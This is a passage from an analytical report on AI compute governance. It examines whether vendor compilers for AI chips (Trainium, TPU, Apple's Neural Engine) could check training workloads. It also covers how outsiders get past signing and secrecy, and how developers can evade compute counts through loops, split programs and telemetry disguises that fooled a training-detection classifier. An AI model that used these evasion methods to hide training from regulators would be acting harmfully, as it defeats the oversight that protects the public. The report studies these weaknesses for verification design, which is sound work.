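| Library of ready-made NKI kernels | Yes | Yes |
| NKI Compiler | Yes | No |
| Driver | Yes | No |
| neuronx-cc | No | No |
| Neuron Runtime | No | No |

AWS has been inconsistent about whether the NKI Compiler's code is public. In December 2025, AWS (2025) announced an "open source NKI Compiler" but said it was in private beta, so only selected customers could try it. For release 2.28, in February 2026, AWS listed a public repository called `aws-neuron/nki`. The repository's description mentioned only NKI's language and programming interfaces, but AWS also invited contributions to the compiler through a link further down the page. The repository was no longer on the list AWS published for release 2.30, in May, but AWS's introduction to NKI still says the compiler's code is on GitHub.

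The list may cover only repositories that accept outside contributions, in which case AWS could publish code without listing it. That might also explain why the driver is missing. AWS says that all but a few of its open-source parts use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute the code, and that the rest follow the licence of another project. This doesn't establish which licence, if any, covers a compiler that is not on the list. Claims that the NKI Compiler is open source are best treated as unconfirmed until AWS lists a repository containing its current code.

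The evidence on neuronx-cc and the runtime is more consistent. AWS does not call either of them open source in either place, so both still seem to be closed. This may change, because SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, reports that AWS plans to open-source its graph compiler in a later phase.

For now, publishing the NKI Compiler's source code would not remove AWS's control over the last stage of compilation. A customer could delete a check from the NKI Compiler, but the kernel would still have to go through the closed back end of neuronx-cc. If AWS published the back end's source too, customers could build a version without the check, and AWS would have to rely on the runtime or the chip to detect code compiled with that version.

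### The largest customers work closest to the chip

In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it was "writing low-level kernels" to work directly with Trainium and contributing to the Neuron software. It was also working on future generations of the chip with Annapurna Labs, the part of Amazon that designs it. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. It had agreed to spend over $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity.

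Amazon similarly says that engineers from the two companies talk almost every day about everything from low-level optimisation to the design of the next chips.

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said what share of Anthropic's computation runs in kernels that Anthropic wrote. SemiAnalysis claims that Anthropic's training and inference use "all custom NKI kernels". If that is right, a graph check would reveal little about the workloads of Trainium's most important customer beyond the shapes of the arrays going in and out of each kernel. Anthropic's statements support the weaker claim that it writes some kernels and considers them important.

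Users do all this work to make their programs faster. On a million chips, a 1% speedup is worth about as much as adding 10,000 chips. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya gives a machine-generated summary of a talk by Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's inference work on Trainium, on how his team optimised its kernels. According to the summary, the team reached 90% utilisation of the part of Trainium3 that multiplies matrices.

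Anthropic also seems to have better access to the chip's instructions than most customers of AI chip companies. Tom Brown, one of its founders, told Semafor that a key benefit of Trainium2 was that Amazon agreed to open up its instruction set. Anthropic has hired engineers who can reverse-engineer the instruction sets of Nvidia's GPUs, work that Brown called "really annoying". Before the partnership, an Anthropic employee with a first-generation Trainium took less than a weekend to find a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down.

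It is unclear what exactly Amazon opened up. It may have meant the access that NKI now gives everyone, or it may have shared further documents with Anthropic. Either way, Trainium users seem less dependent in practice on AWS's compiler than TPU users are on Google's. AWS has published the layout of the NEFF file and describes the chip's instructions in its NKI manuals. Someone writing a rival compiler would also need each instruction's binary encoding. They could work out much of this by compiling a tiny kernel, changing one instruction, recompiling it and comparing the two files. The work would take a long time and might have to be redone for each new chip, but a company that reverse-engineers GPUs could probably do it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or anyone else has built such a compiler, and they have less reason to try now that NKI is available.

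Rules based on training compute target the few companies that train the largest models, and those companies gain the most from writing their own kernels. A check on the graph would therefore work best on small customers, whom the rules mostly don't concern. A large developer's ordinary efforts to make its models faster would take most of the computation out of view, even if the developer had nothing to hide.

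Because AWS has so few large customers, it could ask each of them to hand over the source code of their kernels, or to state how many FLOP each kernel performs, as a condition of renting chips. AWS's engineers may already know some of this from working with Anthropic. AWS would have to rely on the customer's honesty unless it could confirm that the chips were running the kernels it had reviewed.

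### AWS's data centres, customers' compilers

AWS operates the data centres where customers rent Trainium, so it can meter each account and end the rental, as Google can in its own cloud. This gives AWS more control over Trainium than Google has over the TPUs it now sells.

But AWS does not normally run the compiler for these customers. They can compile a program on any virtual machine they rent from AWS or on their own computer, and neither needs a Trainium chip. A developer could run neuronx-cc on an office server with no internet connection and upload only the finished NEFF. The compiler's log, the HLO graph and the source code of any NKI kernels would stay on that server, so AWS would not receive them even though the training run took place in its data centre.

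AWS is better placed to control and record compilation when it runs the model itself. Its Bedrock service lets customers send requests to Claude and other models without renting the chips, and Amazon says that most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium. AWS can presumably decide how those models are compiled and keep a record of it, but this covers only finished models serving customers. To get the same record for a frontier training run, AWS would have to require customers to compile on machines it controls, and Anthropic would have to send AWS the code for its hand-written kernels.

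## Which other AI chips depend on closed compilers, and does the dependence last?

Most companies that design specialised AI chips also supply the compiler, and several keep it closed. This secrecy tends to fade as customers ask for more control and outsiders work out how the chips operate. Apple has stronger control over its Neural Engine. Researchers have documented the engine's program format in detail, but macOS still loads only programs that Apple's own software has compiled and signed.

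### Six chips compared

The entries for chips other than Apple's are based on what their vendors had made public by the date in the last column, so some may be out of date.

| Chip | Is the vendor's compiler open? | Can users write low-level code? | Where does compilation run? | Must loaded code be signed? | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Neural Engine | No | Not through Apple's public tools | On the user's device, in Apple's system software | Yes, under macOS | October 2026 |
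| Cerebras | No | Yes, in Cerebras's language CSL | On ordinary servers attached to the chip | Unclear | 2025 |
| Groq | No | Not in its cloud service | On Groq's machines, for its cloud service | Unclear | 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend | Partly | Yes, in Huawei's language Ascend C | On the user's host | Unclear | September 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Unclear | Yes, in a preview | Unclear | Unclear | January 2026 |
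| Tenstorrent | Yes | Yes | On the user's host | No known requirement | 2025 |

The signing column has so many gaps partly because vendors write their manuals for developers who use the official tools, so they have little reason to explain what the chip does with a file made with other tools.

Groq gives its cloud customers the least access. Most of them never submit a program, because they send text to models that Groq has already compiled. Tenstorrent, at the other extreme, publishes the source code of its compilers and documents its chips' instructions, so anyone can write a rival compiler. A check in Tenstorrent's own compilers would therefore bind only people who chose to use them.

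Huawei's approach is partly open. In August 2025 it promised to open CANN, the software for its Ascend chips. In September it said it would release most of CANN's source code by the end of the year, but for the compiler it promised only open interfaces and access to a "virtual" instruction set. A compiler still has to translate virtual instructions into the chip's real ones. Huawei could therefore attract developers with open tools while keeping control of that last step, much as AWS does with the back end of its Trainium compiler.

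### Who signs programs for Apple's Neural Engine?

The Neural Engine is an accelerator in Apple's iPhones, iPads and Macs, used mostly to run finished models for tasks such as speech recognition. It is far too slow for frontier training. Bryngelson's *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a book-length reverse-engineering study, puts its peak on one 2021 laptop chip at about 12 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, a single engine would need about 26,000 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The engine is relevant here because Apple controls which programs it can load.

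Apple's public route to the Neural Engine is Core ML, a framework that decides which parts of a trained model run on the Neural Engine, the GPU or the CPU. Apple documents almost nothing below Core ML and publishes no instruction set for the engine. Bryngelson worked out the rest by decompiling Apple's software (translating its machine code back into a readable form) and running tests on Macs.

A program reaches the engine in four steps:

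1. An app hands over its network in Apple's IR. The recipient is `aned`, a background program that comes with the operating system.
2. A separate Apple service compiles the network. The app cannot do this part itself.
3. `aned` signs the compiled program.
4. The kernel driver, the part of the operating system that controls the engine, checks the signature and loads the program.

Apple's driver rejects programs that users compile or sign themselves, which enforces the use of Apple's compiler. The public evidence on TPUs and Trainium shows only that users need the vendor's compiler in practice.

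Apple's compiler also runs outside the app, in system software that an app cannot normally alter, whereas a TPU customer has administrative control of the machine where libtpu compiles programs. But `aned` could not count how often a program runs. The *5. Software stack* chapter of the ANE Guide, the online edition of Bryngelson's book, reports that apps on an M1 Mac sent each request to run a program straight to the kernel driver. To count runs, Apple would have to put a counter in the driver.

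Apple has not confirmed any of this. The ANE Guide's *Appendix E. Provenance*, which grades the evidence for each claim, traces the signature checks to the decompiled driver and says that Bryngelson observed the rejection on an M1. It is therefore fairly certain that a self-built program fails to load on an M1, and slightly less certain that the signature check is the reason.

### What the signature covers

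The driver makes three checks before it loads a program. It verifies a cryptographic signature over the compiled program's bytes. It confirms that the file on disk is one the system trusts, which stops someone from swapping the file after the first check. It also ties the program to the app that submitted it, so another app cannot take it over.

Changing one instruction would invalidate the signature, and only someone with the signing key could make a new one. The hash in a Trainium executable offers no such protection.

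The engine's firmware does no cryptography. According to the ANE Guide's *32. Security and isolation*, it checks only that a program is well formed, for example that its memory regions don't overlap, and relies on the driver to have verified where the program came from. So the operating system, not the chip, controls whose code may run.

The model's weights seem easier to change than its instructions. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026), a system for running language models on the Neural Engine, needed to update the weights after every training step, and recompiling took about 4.2 seconds each time. Kumaresan instead unloaded the program, replaced its weight files and loaded it again, which took about half a second and skipped the compiler. Either the signature doesn't cover those files or `aned` signs the program again at each reload. In both cases, the developer can compile a program once and then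 run it with weights that the compiler never received.

The signature also doesn't show whether Apple approves of a workload. According to Bryngelson, `aned` will sign whatever the compiler accepts, and the compiler rejects programs for technical reasons, such as an operation the engine doesn't support.

### Have outsiders run their own programs?

Outsiders have run their own models on the Neural Engine, including some that Apple's public tools would not have allowed. But on a Mac with its normal protections in place, they have always needed Apple's software to compile and sign the code.

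Kumaresan used Orion to run GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at more than 170 tokens (word fragments) per second. He also used it to train a 110-million-parameter language model for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes, splitting the work between the Neural Engine and the ordinary processor. Bryngelson's *ANEForge* (2026) describes a Python package that runs the whole training step on the Neural Engine. An image classifier trained this way reached 71.2% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 72.9% for a similar model trained in PyTorch.

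Apple's public tools support only limited fine-tuning, and they calculate the weight changes on processors other than the Neural Engine. Kumaresan and Bryngelson trained models on the engine by calling undocumented interfaces below Core ML, without special permission from Apple. Apple's software compiled and signed their training programs like any others. To prevent training on the engine, Apple would have to add a rule to the compiler or to `aned`, because leaving training out of Core ML has not stopped it.

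Two earlier projects loaded programs without going through `aned` in the usual way. In 2020 and 2021, developers of tinygrad, an open-source framework, ran single operations on the engine from macOS. They used programs that Apple's tools had already compiled and had to patch a macOS security check to give Python a permission that Apple restricts.

The other project, *Asahi Neural Engine* by a developer called eiln, is a reverse-engineered driver that lets Linux use the engine. Apple's kernel driver doesn't run under Linux, so its signature check presumably doesn't apply there. But the project had no full compiler of its own, so its users compiled models on macOS and converted the result, according to Bryngelson. It seems that Linux users were no longer forced to use Apple's compiler but still needed it in practice.

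Apple has since added another barrier on the M5 chip, where programs for the Neural Engine run inside an isolated component that the rest of the operating system can reach only through a narrow channel. Replacing the kernel driver may no longer be enough to get around Apple's checks, although this would need testing.

### Why closed toolchains open up

The practical need for a vendor's compiler can weaken without anyone trying to evade a rule, because customers want faster programs, vendors want more customers, and some outsiders want to know how the chip works.

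**Customers ask for control because it makes their programs faster.** Anthropic's hand-written kernels for Trainium are the largest known example, but control also speeds up programs on laptops. Bryngelson tested an attention block, a standard part of a language model, that originally took five calls to the Neural Engine. Each call adds a fixed delay, so combining them into one program made the block 3.8 to 5.3 times faster on short inputs.

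Customers can also gain control while still using the vendor's compiler. Draw Things, which makes an image-generation app, explains in *Making Apple Neural Engine work in a custom inference stack* how it kept control of memory and scheduling. It uses Core ML for the operations that suit the Neural Engine and runs the rest of the model through its own software. Apple's compiler still compiles everything that runs on the engine, but it no longer receives the whole model.

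**Vendors open their tools to attract developers.** Most AI developers already have code that works on Nvidia's GPUs, so a new chip has to be worth the trouble of switching. If the tools are open, customers can fix bugs and add missing operations without waiting for the vendor. This probably explains much of why Huawei and Tenstorrent have opened their tools, and why Microsoft's preview for Maia included Triton, an open-source language that many GPU programmers already know. The incentive is strongest for vendors with few users. Apple has little need to open the Neural Engine, because app developers will write for the iPhone anyway.

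**Outsiders document the chips.** Bryngelson decoded the Neural Engine's program format down to individual fields. The ANE Guide's *23. Program and container format* explains the main records in the 1,140 bytes of instructions for a program that multiplies its input by a 64 × 64 matrix. The book also describes 28 versions of the engine, most of which Bryngelson never tested and knows only from Apple's compiler and other system software.

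With this much information, a skilled team could probably start writing a rival compiler. But they could not load the compiler's output on an ordinary Mac, because they would still lack Apple's signing key. If Apple had relied on secrecy alone, the book would have removed much of its control.

### Generating a compiler from a description

Someone who knows a chip's instructions still has to write the compiler, which has usually been slow work for specialists. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2026) describes ACT, a tool that automates much of this work. ACT takes a description of what each instruction does and generates a compiler backend, the part that produces code for a particular chip. Google's open-source XLA code handles the rest of the compilation.

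To multiply the two 4,096-wide matrices, for example, XLA would divide them into blocks and write the loop that works through the blocks. The backend from ACT would only have to produce instructions for one pass of the loop.

It does this in two phases. The first chooses the instructions. A calculation can usually be written in many equivalent ways, and a compiler that commits to one too early can miss a better one. ACT's backend uses a technique called equality saturation, which keeps many equivalent versions and searches them for one that the chip's instructions can carry out.

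The second phase decides where to put the data. Most AI chips have small, fast memories that software has to manage, so the backend must choose addresses that give each instruction access to its inputs without overwriting data still in use. ACT treats this as a constraint problem. If no set of addresses works, the backend can go back and try different instructions.

Jain and colleagues used ACT to generate backends for six platforms, including Trainium, Intel's AMX matrix unit and Google's first TPU. The backends matched or beat existing compilers and expert-written kernels, with speedups of up to 6.88 times. On Trainium, ACT could compile 2.3 times as many small programs as AWS's own compiler. It took only 529 milliseconds to compile a program of 390 operations, which is large for a single kernel but tiny next to a full model.

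ACT needs a description of a chip's instruction set and cannot discover one that is secret. For Trainium, the researchers could use the instructions that AWS publishes for NKI. Their backend produces NKI instructions, which AWS's tools presumably still have to turn into the final executable. The TPU in their tests was the first generation, whose design Google has described in research papers, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do the same for the TPUs Google rents out today.

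Building a working backend from a stolen or reverse-engineered manual used to be a long engineering project. A tool like ACT could make it much faster, which would make leaks more valuable. A vendor that relies on a practical requirement therefore has to depend more heavily on keeping its instructions secret.

### Why a rival compiler is still hard to build

A compiler can produce correct code that is too slow to be useful. Bryngelson measured a chain of matrix multiplications on the Neural Engine at 12 trillion FLOP per second when its intermediate data fitted into the engine's 2 MB working memory, and at about 4.8 trillion when it didn't. A compiler that caused the same slowdown on a cluster of 10,000 chips would waste the equivalent of 6,000 of them.

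Correctness is also hard to achieve because chips have undocumented quirks. Kumaresan lists 20 restrictions on Neural Engine programs. For example, a program's inputs must be in alphabetical order by name, or the engine uses the wrong data without reporting an error. Bryngelson checked randomly generated programs against a reference calculation and found six cases where even Apple's own compiler accepted a program but compiled it incorrectly. In a long training run, an error like this could ruin weeks of work before anyone noticed.

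The work also goes out of date. In the Neural Engine's program format, field positions and sizes change between chip generations, so a tool written for the M1 can't be assumed to work on the M5. Data-centre chips change quickly too, and a team that took two years to write a compiler might finish when its target customers were about to replace the hardware. ACT reduces this work, since a new chip would need a new description instead of a new compiler. Jain and colleagues cite fast hardware changes as one reason they built it.

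Data-centre chips are harder to study than laptop chips. Bryngelson could read the Neural Engine's compiler, driver and unencrypted firmware on a Mac and test ideas on the same machine. Someone who rents a TPU can start with the copy of the compiler in libtpu, but cannot open the chip or inspect its firmware, and Google can close the account. Groq's cloud customers don't receive a compiler at all. Vendors lose some of this protection when they sell the hardware, as Google has begun to do with TPUs.

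### How long could secrecy last?

The Neural Engine's history gives a rough idea of how long this work takes. The tinygrad developers were running operations on it by 2021, within about a year of the first M1 Macs. Bryngelson published a full account of the format in June 2026, almost nine years after the first iPhone with a Neural Engine. But mostly volunteers and academics did this work, and little depended on how quickly they finished.

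A large AI developer or a government could move faster. It could hire engineers who have done similar work on GPUs, and a few million dollars for a rival compiler is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Against such an organisation, secrecy alone might prevent a rival compiler for a year or two after a new data-centre chip appears, though this is a guess from very few cases. The delay could be shorter if coding agents become good at reverse engineering or if someone leaks the documentation.

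Most other customers would probably never try to write their own compiler. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips gains nothing from doing so when the vendor's compiler works well, so such customers could, in practice, need the closed compiler for the chip's whole working life.

Keeping the instruction set secret may not restrict a vendor's largest customers at all. Amazon reportedly opened up Trainium's instruction set to Anthropic, and other vendors could do the same for any customer that might buy a million chips. To restrict such customers, a vendor would need a control that still works once they know the instruction set, such as Apple's signature check.

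## What can a compiler tell about an AI workload?

A compiler can read which operations a program contains, how large its arrays are and, in most cases, how many chips it will use. It can then estimate how much arithmetic one run takes. It cannot determine how often the program will run, what data it will process or what the developer wants the results for, and most rules on AI training depend on at least one of these.

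### What an HLO graph contains

Frameworks pass programs to XLA in a format called StableHLO. OpenXLA, the open-source project behind both, publishes the *StableHLO Specification*, which begins with a very small neural network. The program flattens a 28 × 28 image into a row of 784 numbers, multiplies the row by a 784 × 10 matrix of weights, adds ten more numbers and replaces any negative results with zero. Someone who has studied machine learning would probably guess that it recognises handwritten digits, because a famous dataset of them has images of that size and ten classes. Nothing in the program confirms the guess. The inputs are named "image", "weights" and "bias", but the program would work the same if the programmer replaced these names with numbers.

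The graph of a frontier model is far larger but holds the same kinds of information.

| Feature of the workload | Is it in the HLO graph? |
|---|---|
| Types of operation | Yes, except inside custom calls |
| Array shapes | Usually exact, but the developer can leave some dimensions open |
| Number formats | Yes |
| Division across chips | Yes, for chips that run the program together |
| Backward pass and weight update | Yes, if the developer compiles the whole training step as one program |
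| Numbers fixed at compile time | Yes |
| Values of the weights | No, if they arrive at run time |
| Training data and users' requests | No |
| Purpose | No, although shapes can offer clues |
| Number of runs | No |

Every operation except the custom call comes from a fixed list with published definitions, so an inspector has a limited number of operations to learn. Six are collectives, which groups of chips carry out jointly. One of them, all-reduce, adds up arrays from a group of chips and gives each chip the total. Chips that have trained on different batches of data use it to combine their results, so an all-reduce over arrays with the same shapes as the weights is a fairly good sign of training.

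The backward pass is a better sign of training. This is the part of a training step that works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and inference doesn't need it. Some scientific simulations use the same technique, so it doesn't prove that a workload is AI training.

Inspecting a graph does not require the chips it is meant for. *Flint* (Yoo, Man and colleagues, 2026) captured the graphs of large distributed workloads from PyTorch's compiler without a GPU cluster. The tool makes PyTorch behave as if it were running on a cluster of the chosen size, then collects the operations, their shapes, the backward pass and the communication between GPUs. The compiler's graph shows directly which operations depend on which, whereas some earlier tools recorded calls to Nvidia's low-level GPU software and could only infer the dependencies from the order of the calls.

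An auditor could use this method to rebuild the graph of a declared workload from its source code. But a developer can compile a program for 100,000 chips without owning any of them, so a compile log entry does not prove that the workload ran.

A compiler has a number's value only if the programmer fixes it in advance. JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* gives the example of a function that doubles x and adds y. If the programmer fixes x at 7, the graph contains the constant 14 and an addition. If x is supplied at run time, the graph contains only a shape and number format for x. Weights change at every training step, so developers normally supply them at run time. When they do, the compiler can't distinguish a model that is starting training from one that has nearly finished, or a developer's own weights from a stolen copy.

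Matrix shapes offer some clues about a workload's purpose. The last matrix in a language model usually has one column for each token in the model's vocabulary, often more than 100,000, while a model of protein sequences may need only a few dozen. These clues are reliable only when developers aren't trying to disguise their workloads, because a developer could add unused columns with little extra computation.

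### How much arithmetic one training step takes

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOP, by the same count as for the 4,096-wide product. The graph contains all three dimensions.

Suppose a layer of a language model processes 4,096 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers, using a weight matrix of 8,192 by 28,672. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 28,672 FLOP, or about 1.92 × 10¹². The matrix holds about 235 million weights, so that is 2 FLOP per weight per token.

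The backward pass adds two products of the same size. One calculates how to change the layer's weights, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. (The one-layer network that illustrated a TPU training step needed only the first, because it had no earlier layer.) Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, likewise put the compute for a backward pass at about twice that for a forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, this gives the common rule of thumb that total training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

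A dense model with 400 billion weights that trains on 16 million tokens per step needs 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁷ = 3.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. A compiler that received the whole step as one graph could get close to this figure by adding up the FLOP in the graph's matrix multiplications.

XLA already makes estimates of this kind because it needs them to produce fast code. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2021) lists four figures that XLA calculates for each small group of operations: the FLOP, the bytes read, the bytes written and the number of instructions for a special unit on the chip. The paper calls these estimates because the analysis does not model exactly what the compiler's last stage will do. Programmers can get the FLOP figure through JAX, but according to its documentation, some platforms don't provide one and the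 figure may change from one day to the next.

A regulator would also have to define which operations count, because a chip can perform more of them than the program's graph contains. For example, StableHLO lets a programmer request extra precision by having the chip carry out one multiplication in the graph as six in a shorter number format. Compilers also repeat some calculations to save memory, and pad matrices to fit the hardware.

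None of this matters much for a threshold as coarse as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, which the model above would reach after about 260,000 steps. A 5% error in the FLOP per step would move that point by about 13,000 steps, or less than two days of training on 8,192 chips. The number of steps is much harder to establish than the FLOP per step.

### One compilation can cover the whole run

Suppose each of the 8,192 chips can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A step then takes 11.7 seconds, and the run passes the EU threshold after about 35 days. If the shapes never change, the developer can compile the step once at the start and use the same executable for all 260,000 steps.

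A ten-minute test of the same model, which would take about 50 steps, would produce the same entry in the compile log as a year-long run. To turn the entry into a total, someone has to multiply it by the number of times the program ran, which the compiler has no access to.

The runtime starts the executable, so it is a natural place to count steps. But a TPU customer has administrative control over the machine that runs Google's runtime, and could alter the counter or its record. A developer who reported a tenth of the steps would reduce the declared total by 90%, even if every graph in the log were genuine and complete. The count therefore has to come from software or hardware that the developer can't change, and should be protected at least as well as the graph.

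### Custom calls, loops and split programs

The example so far assumes that one graph contains the whole training step and that the compiler can read all of it. Either assumption can fail, often for reasons unrelated to evasion.

A compiler could approve a graph before anyone has supplied the code behind one of its custom calls. According to OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls*, developers describe the outside operation to XLA at compile time and register its code at run time. Pallas and NKI kernels are less of a problem because the vendor's tools also compile the kernel.

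If a check counts an unreadable call as zero FLOP, the total is too low. If it rejects the program, it blocks many of the fastest kernels. The developer could declare the call's FLOP instead, but then the regulator is relying on self-reporting again.

Open-ended loops are as much of a problem in StableHLO as in NKI kernels. The compiler can usually work out how many times a loop repeats if its condition compares a counter with a constant, but it can't if the limit isn't known until run time.

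Loops also make a count of runs unreliable. OpenXLA describes an interface called infeed that lets a running program read new data. A developer could put the training step in a loop, start the program once and supply one batch after another for 35 days. The compile log would contain one entry and the run counter would show one run. Developers may have innocent reasons to write programs this way, since the chip spends less time waiting for the host. A reliable counter would therefore have to count loop repetitions or arithmetic operations as well as launches.

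The operations that run can also depend on the data. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many groups of weights, selected while the model runs. Petrie and Aarne note that a standard static graph can't describe this routing in advance. The compiler can still calculate an upper bound on the amount of computation if the developer limits the number of tokens each group may receive. If the developer leaves an array dimension open, which StableHLO permits, the compiler can't calculate an upper bound from the graph.

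Finally, a developer can divide a workload into several programs. Large models often run as a pipeline, with different chips holding different layers, and StableHLO allows the chips to run different programs. The 400-billion-weight model could become 16 programs of 25 billion weights each, and a rule against programs with more than 100 billion weights would not apply to any of them. Someone reading the log might notice that one program's output has the same shape as another's input, but many unrelated programs have matching shapes too.

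A developer can also split a workload over time, by saving the weights and later continuing under another name. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to handle both kinds of splitting, in which each accelerator keeps a running total of its FLOP and sends the total along with any data it passes to another accelerator. Every result then comes with a list of all the computation that could have contributed to it. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 MB.

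The method must also handle data from outside the cluster, because the results of an unreported training run could enter as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect samples of such data, or that the system delay its use. If the system stopped each workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month delay on outside data, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting. A compiler can't track this data, since it finishes before any data moves. Petrie and Aarne assign that job to hardware that all of an accelerator's data has to pass through.

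### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, limits how far better analysis can solve these problems. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This means no compiler could take arbitrary code and always answer correctly whether it trains a neural network.

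The theorem applies only to what programs do, so a compiler can still examine what they contain. For example, it can always list the matrix products in a graph or find the largest array.

It also depends on programs being able to loop without a limit. A graph with fixed shapes and no open-ended loops always finishes, and a compiler can find its FLOP by addition. Most of a typical training step looks like this. (Strictly, even a looping program with fixed shapes can be in only a finite number of states, so the theorem doesn't apply to it in pure form. But the number of states is so large that checking them all is out of the question.)

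The theorem rules out a check that is right about every program, but a compiler could still accept only programs it can fully analyse and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. For example, it could require every loop to have a constant limit. Some developers would then have to rewrite harmless code or would lose features they need.

A monitor can also always determine whether a program performs more than 10²⁵ FLOP on given data by running it and stopping if the count reaches that number, though this takes as much computing as the training run. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about logging each operation as it happens. The log records what the program did at each branch, so nobody needs to predict it. They are unsure how much Rice's theorem matters for AI workloads, and for rules about compute it seems to be a minor obstacle compared with the missing step count.

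The same program can train a model on novels or on virus genomes, and even a perfect analysis of the code would not reveal which. The theorem therefore makes no difference to rules about purpose.

### Four approaches to verification

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to verify claims about computations. They have new hardware in mind, but each would use a compiler differently.

With *transparent logging*, the system keeps records for people to audit. It might save hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. Later, the developer would hand over the full memory contents that match the hashes, and the code and data that explain how the model got from one snapshot to the next. A compile log would help the auditor follow the code. But the developer would have to reveal a great deal, and the audit could take skilled engineers a long time.

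*Automated scanning* classifies workloads from signs such as power use, memory use and traffic between chips, without requiring developers to change anything. It can raise false alarms and miss real violations. A developer may not want to reveal the real workload to clear a false alarm, so Petrie and Aarne suggest submitting a small harmless program that triggers the same alarm. They also suggest running newer classifiers on old logs, which would make cheating riskier because it could be discovered later. A language model could also review the logs, as long as it ran locally to prevent leaks.

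With *compute graph declaration*, the system checks that the chip carries out the operations the developer declared. A static declaration describes all the operations in advance, so the system can reject a workload before it starts. An HLO graph already contains most of the information a static declaration needs, and a vendor's compiler would receive it without extra work by the developer. A dynamic declaration reports each operation as the chip performs it. This works better for loops and routing, but the system can't detect a violation before the workload starts.

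Dynamic declarations produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs ten kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 kB to describe. At that rate, one chip produces 10 kB of declarations per second and 100,000 chips produce 1 GB per second. At a million chips, the log would grow faster than a solid-state drive can write it. Even the 8,192-chip run above would produce about 250 terabytes over its 35 days.

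Ten kernels per second looks low, because at 40% utilisation a chip takes about 5 milliseconds to compute the 1.92 × 10¹² FLOP product, so it could run about 200 of them per second if it did nothing else. But training repeats the same step, so the log compresses well. With a compiler, the log can store the graph of the step once and then add a short entry each time the step runs. If each of the 8,192 chips added 100 bytes per step, the entries for the whole run would total about 200 GB. This only works if the step is one program, or a few, and if the entries are trustworthy.

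*Framework-based verification* is the published approach most similar to a mandatory compiler. It lets developers reach the hardware only through a limited framework. The framework leaves out functions that forbidden workloads need, and it can also collect facts such as the number of layers as a normal part of building a model. Petrie and Aarne describe, as an example, a framework that accepts only static descriptions, so developers can't write a loop whose length depends on data.

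A compiler could enforce the same limits by rejecting open-ended loops, open dimensions and custom calls. Developers could keep writing JAX or PyTorch, because the checks would work on a graph these frameworks already produce. But a compiler this strict would ban the hand-written kernels that the largest customers depend on. A milder version might accept kernels the vendor has reviewed. Petrie and Aarne think it could be easier to adapt an existing tool such as PyTorch than to build a new one, but warn that its code wasn't written to be secure. XLA's developers wrote it to make programs fast, so it probably has the same weakness.

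### Detecting training from a chip's telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari tested the scanning approach fairly thoroughly by trying to detect training from a GPU's telemetry, the readings a chip reports about its own condition. Once per second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide without slowing down the workload: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. None of the readings contains code, weights or data.

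They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised in some way, and 352 were inference runs. The remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a 30-second stretch of readings comes from training or from something else. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not learned from. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, it was still right on at least 99% of the undisguised workloads on that model.

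The classifier mislabelled about 3% of the non-training stretches as training. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs running only inference, that would mean around 300 false alarms in any half minute. Averaging over hours and over neighbouring GPUs should remove most of them, unless the same unusual workload causes the error every time. A regulator could also adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more training.

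### How well does detection hold up against deception?

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to make training look like something else, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise, which broadly changed how intensively the GPU worked or mixed training with other tasks.

The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had examples of. To estimate how it would do against new ones, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises that didn't rely on knowledge of the classifier. The classifier was best at detecting disguises that spread training over several GPUs, catching at least 99.6% of them.

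The classifier performed much worse when the evader had studied an earlier version of it. Some of the resulting disguises fooled that earlier version up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises of the same kind, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of those not included in its training data. The hardest to detect was a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, a method not used to train frontier models from scratch.

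Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Under an international agreement, it might be normal. As Petrie and Aarne point out, some agreements require every party to be able to inspect the mechanism, and keeping a classifier secret from a state would be hard anyway.

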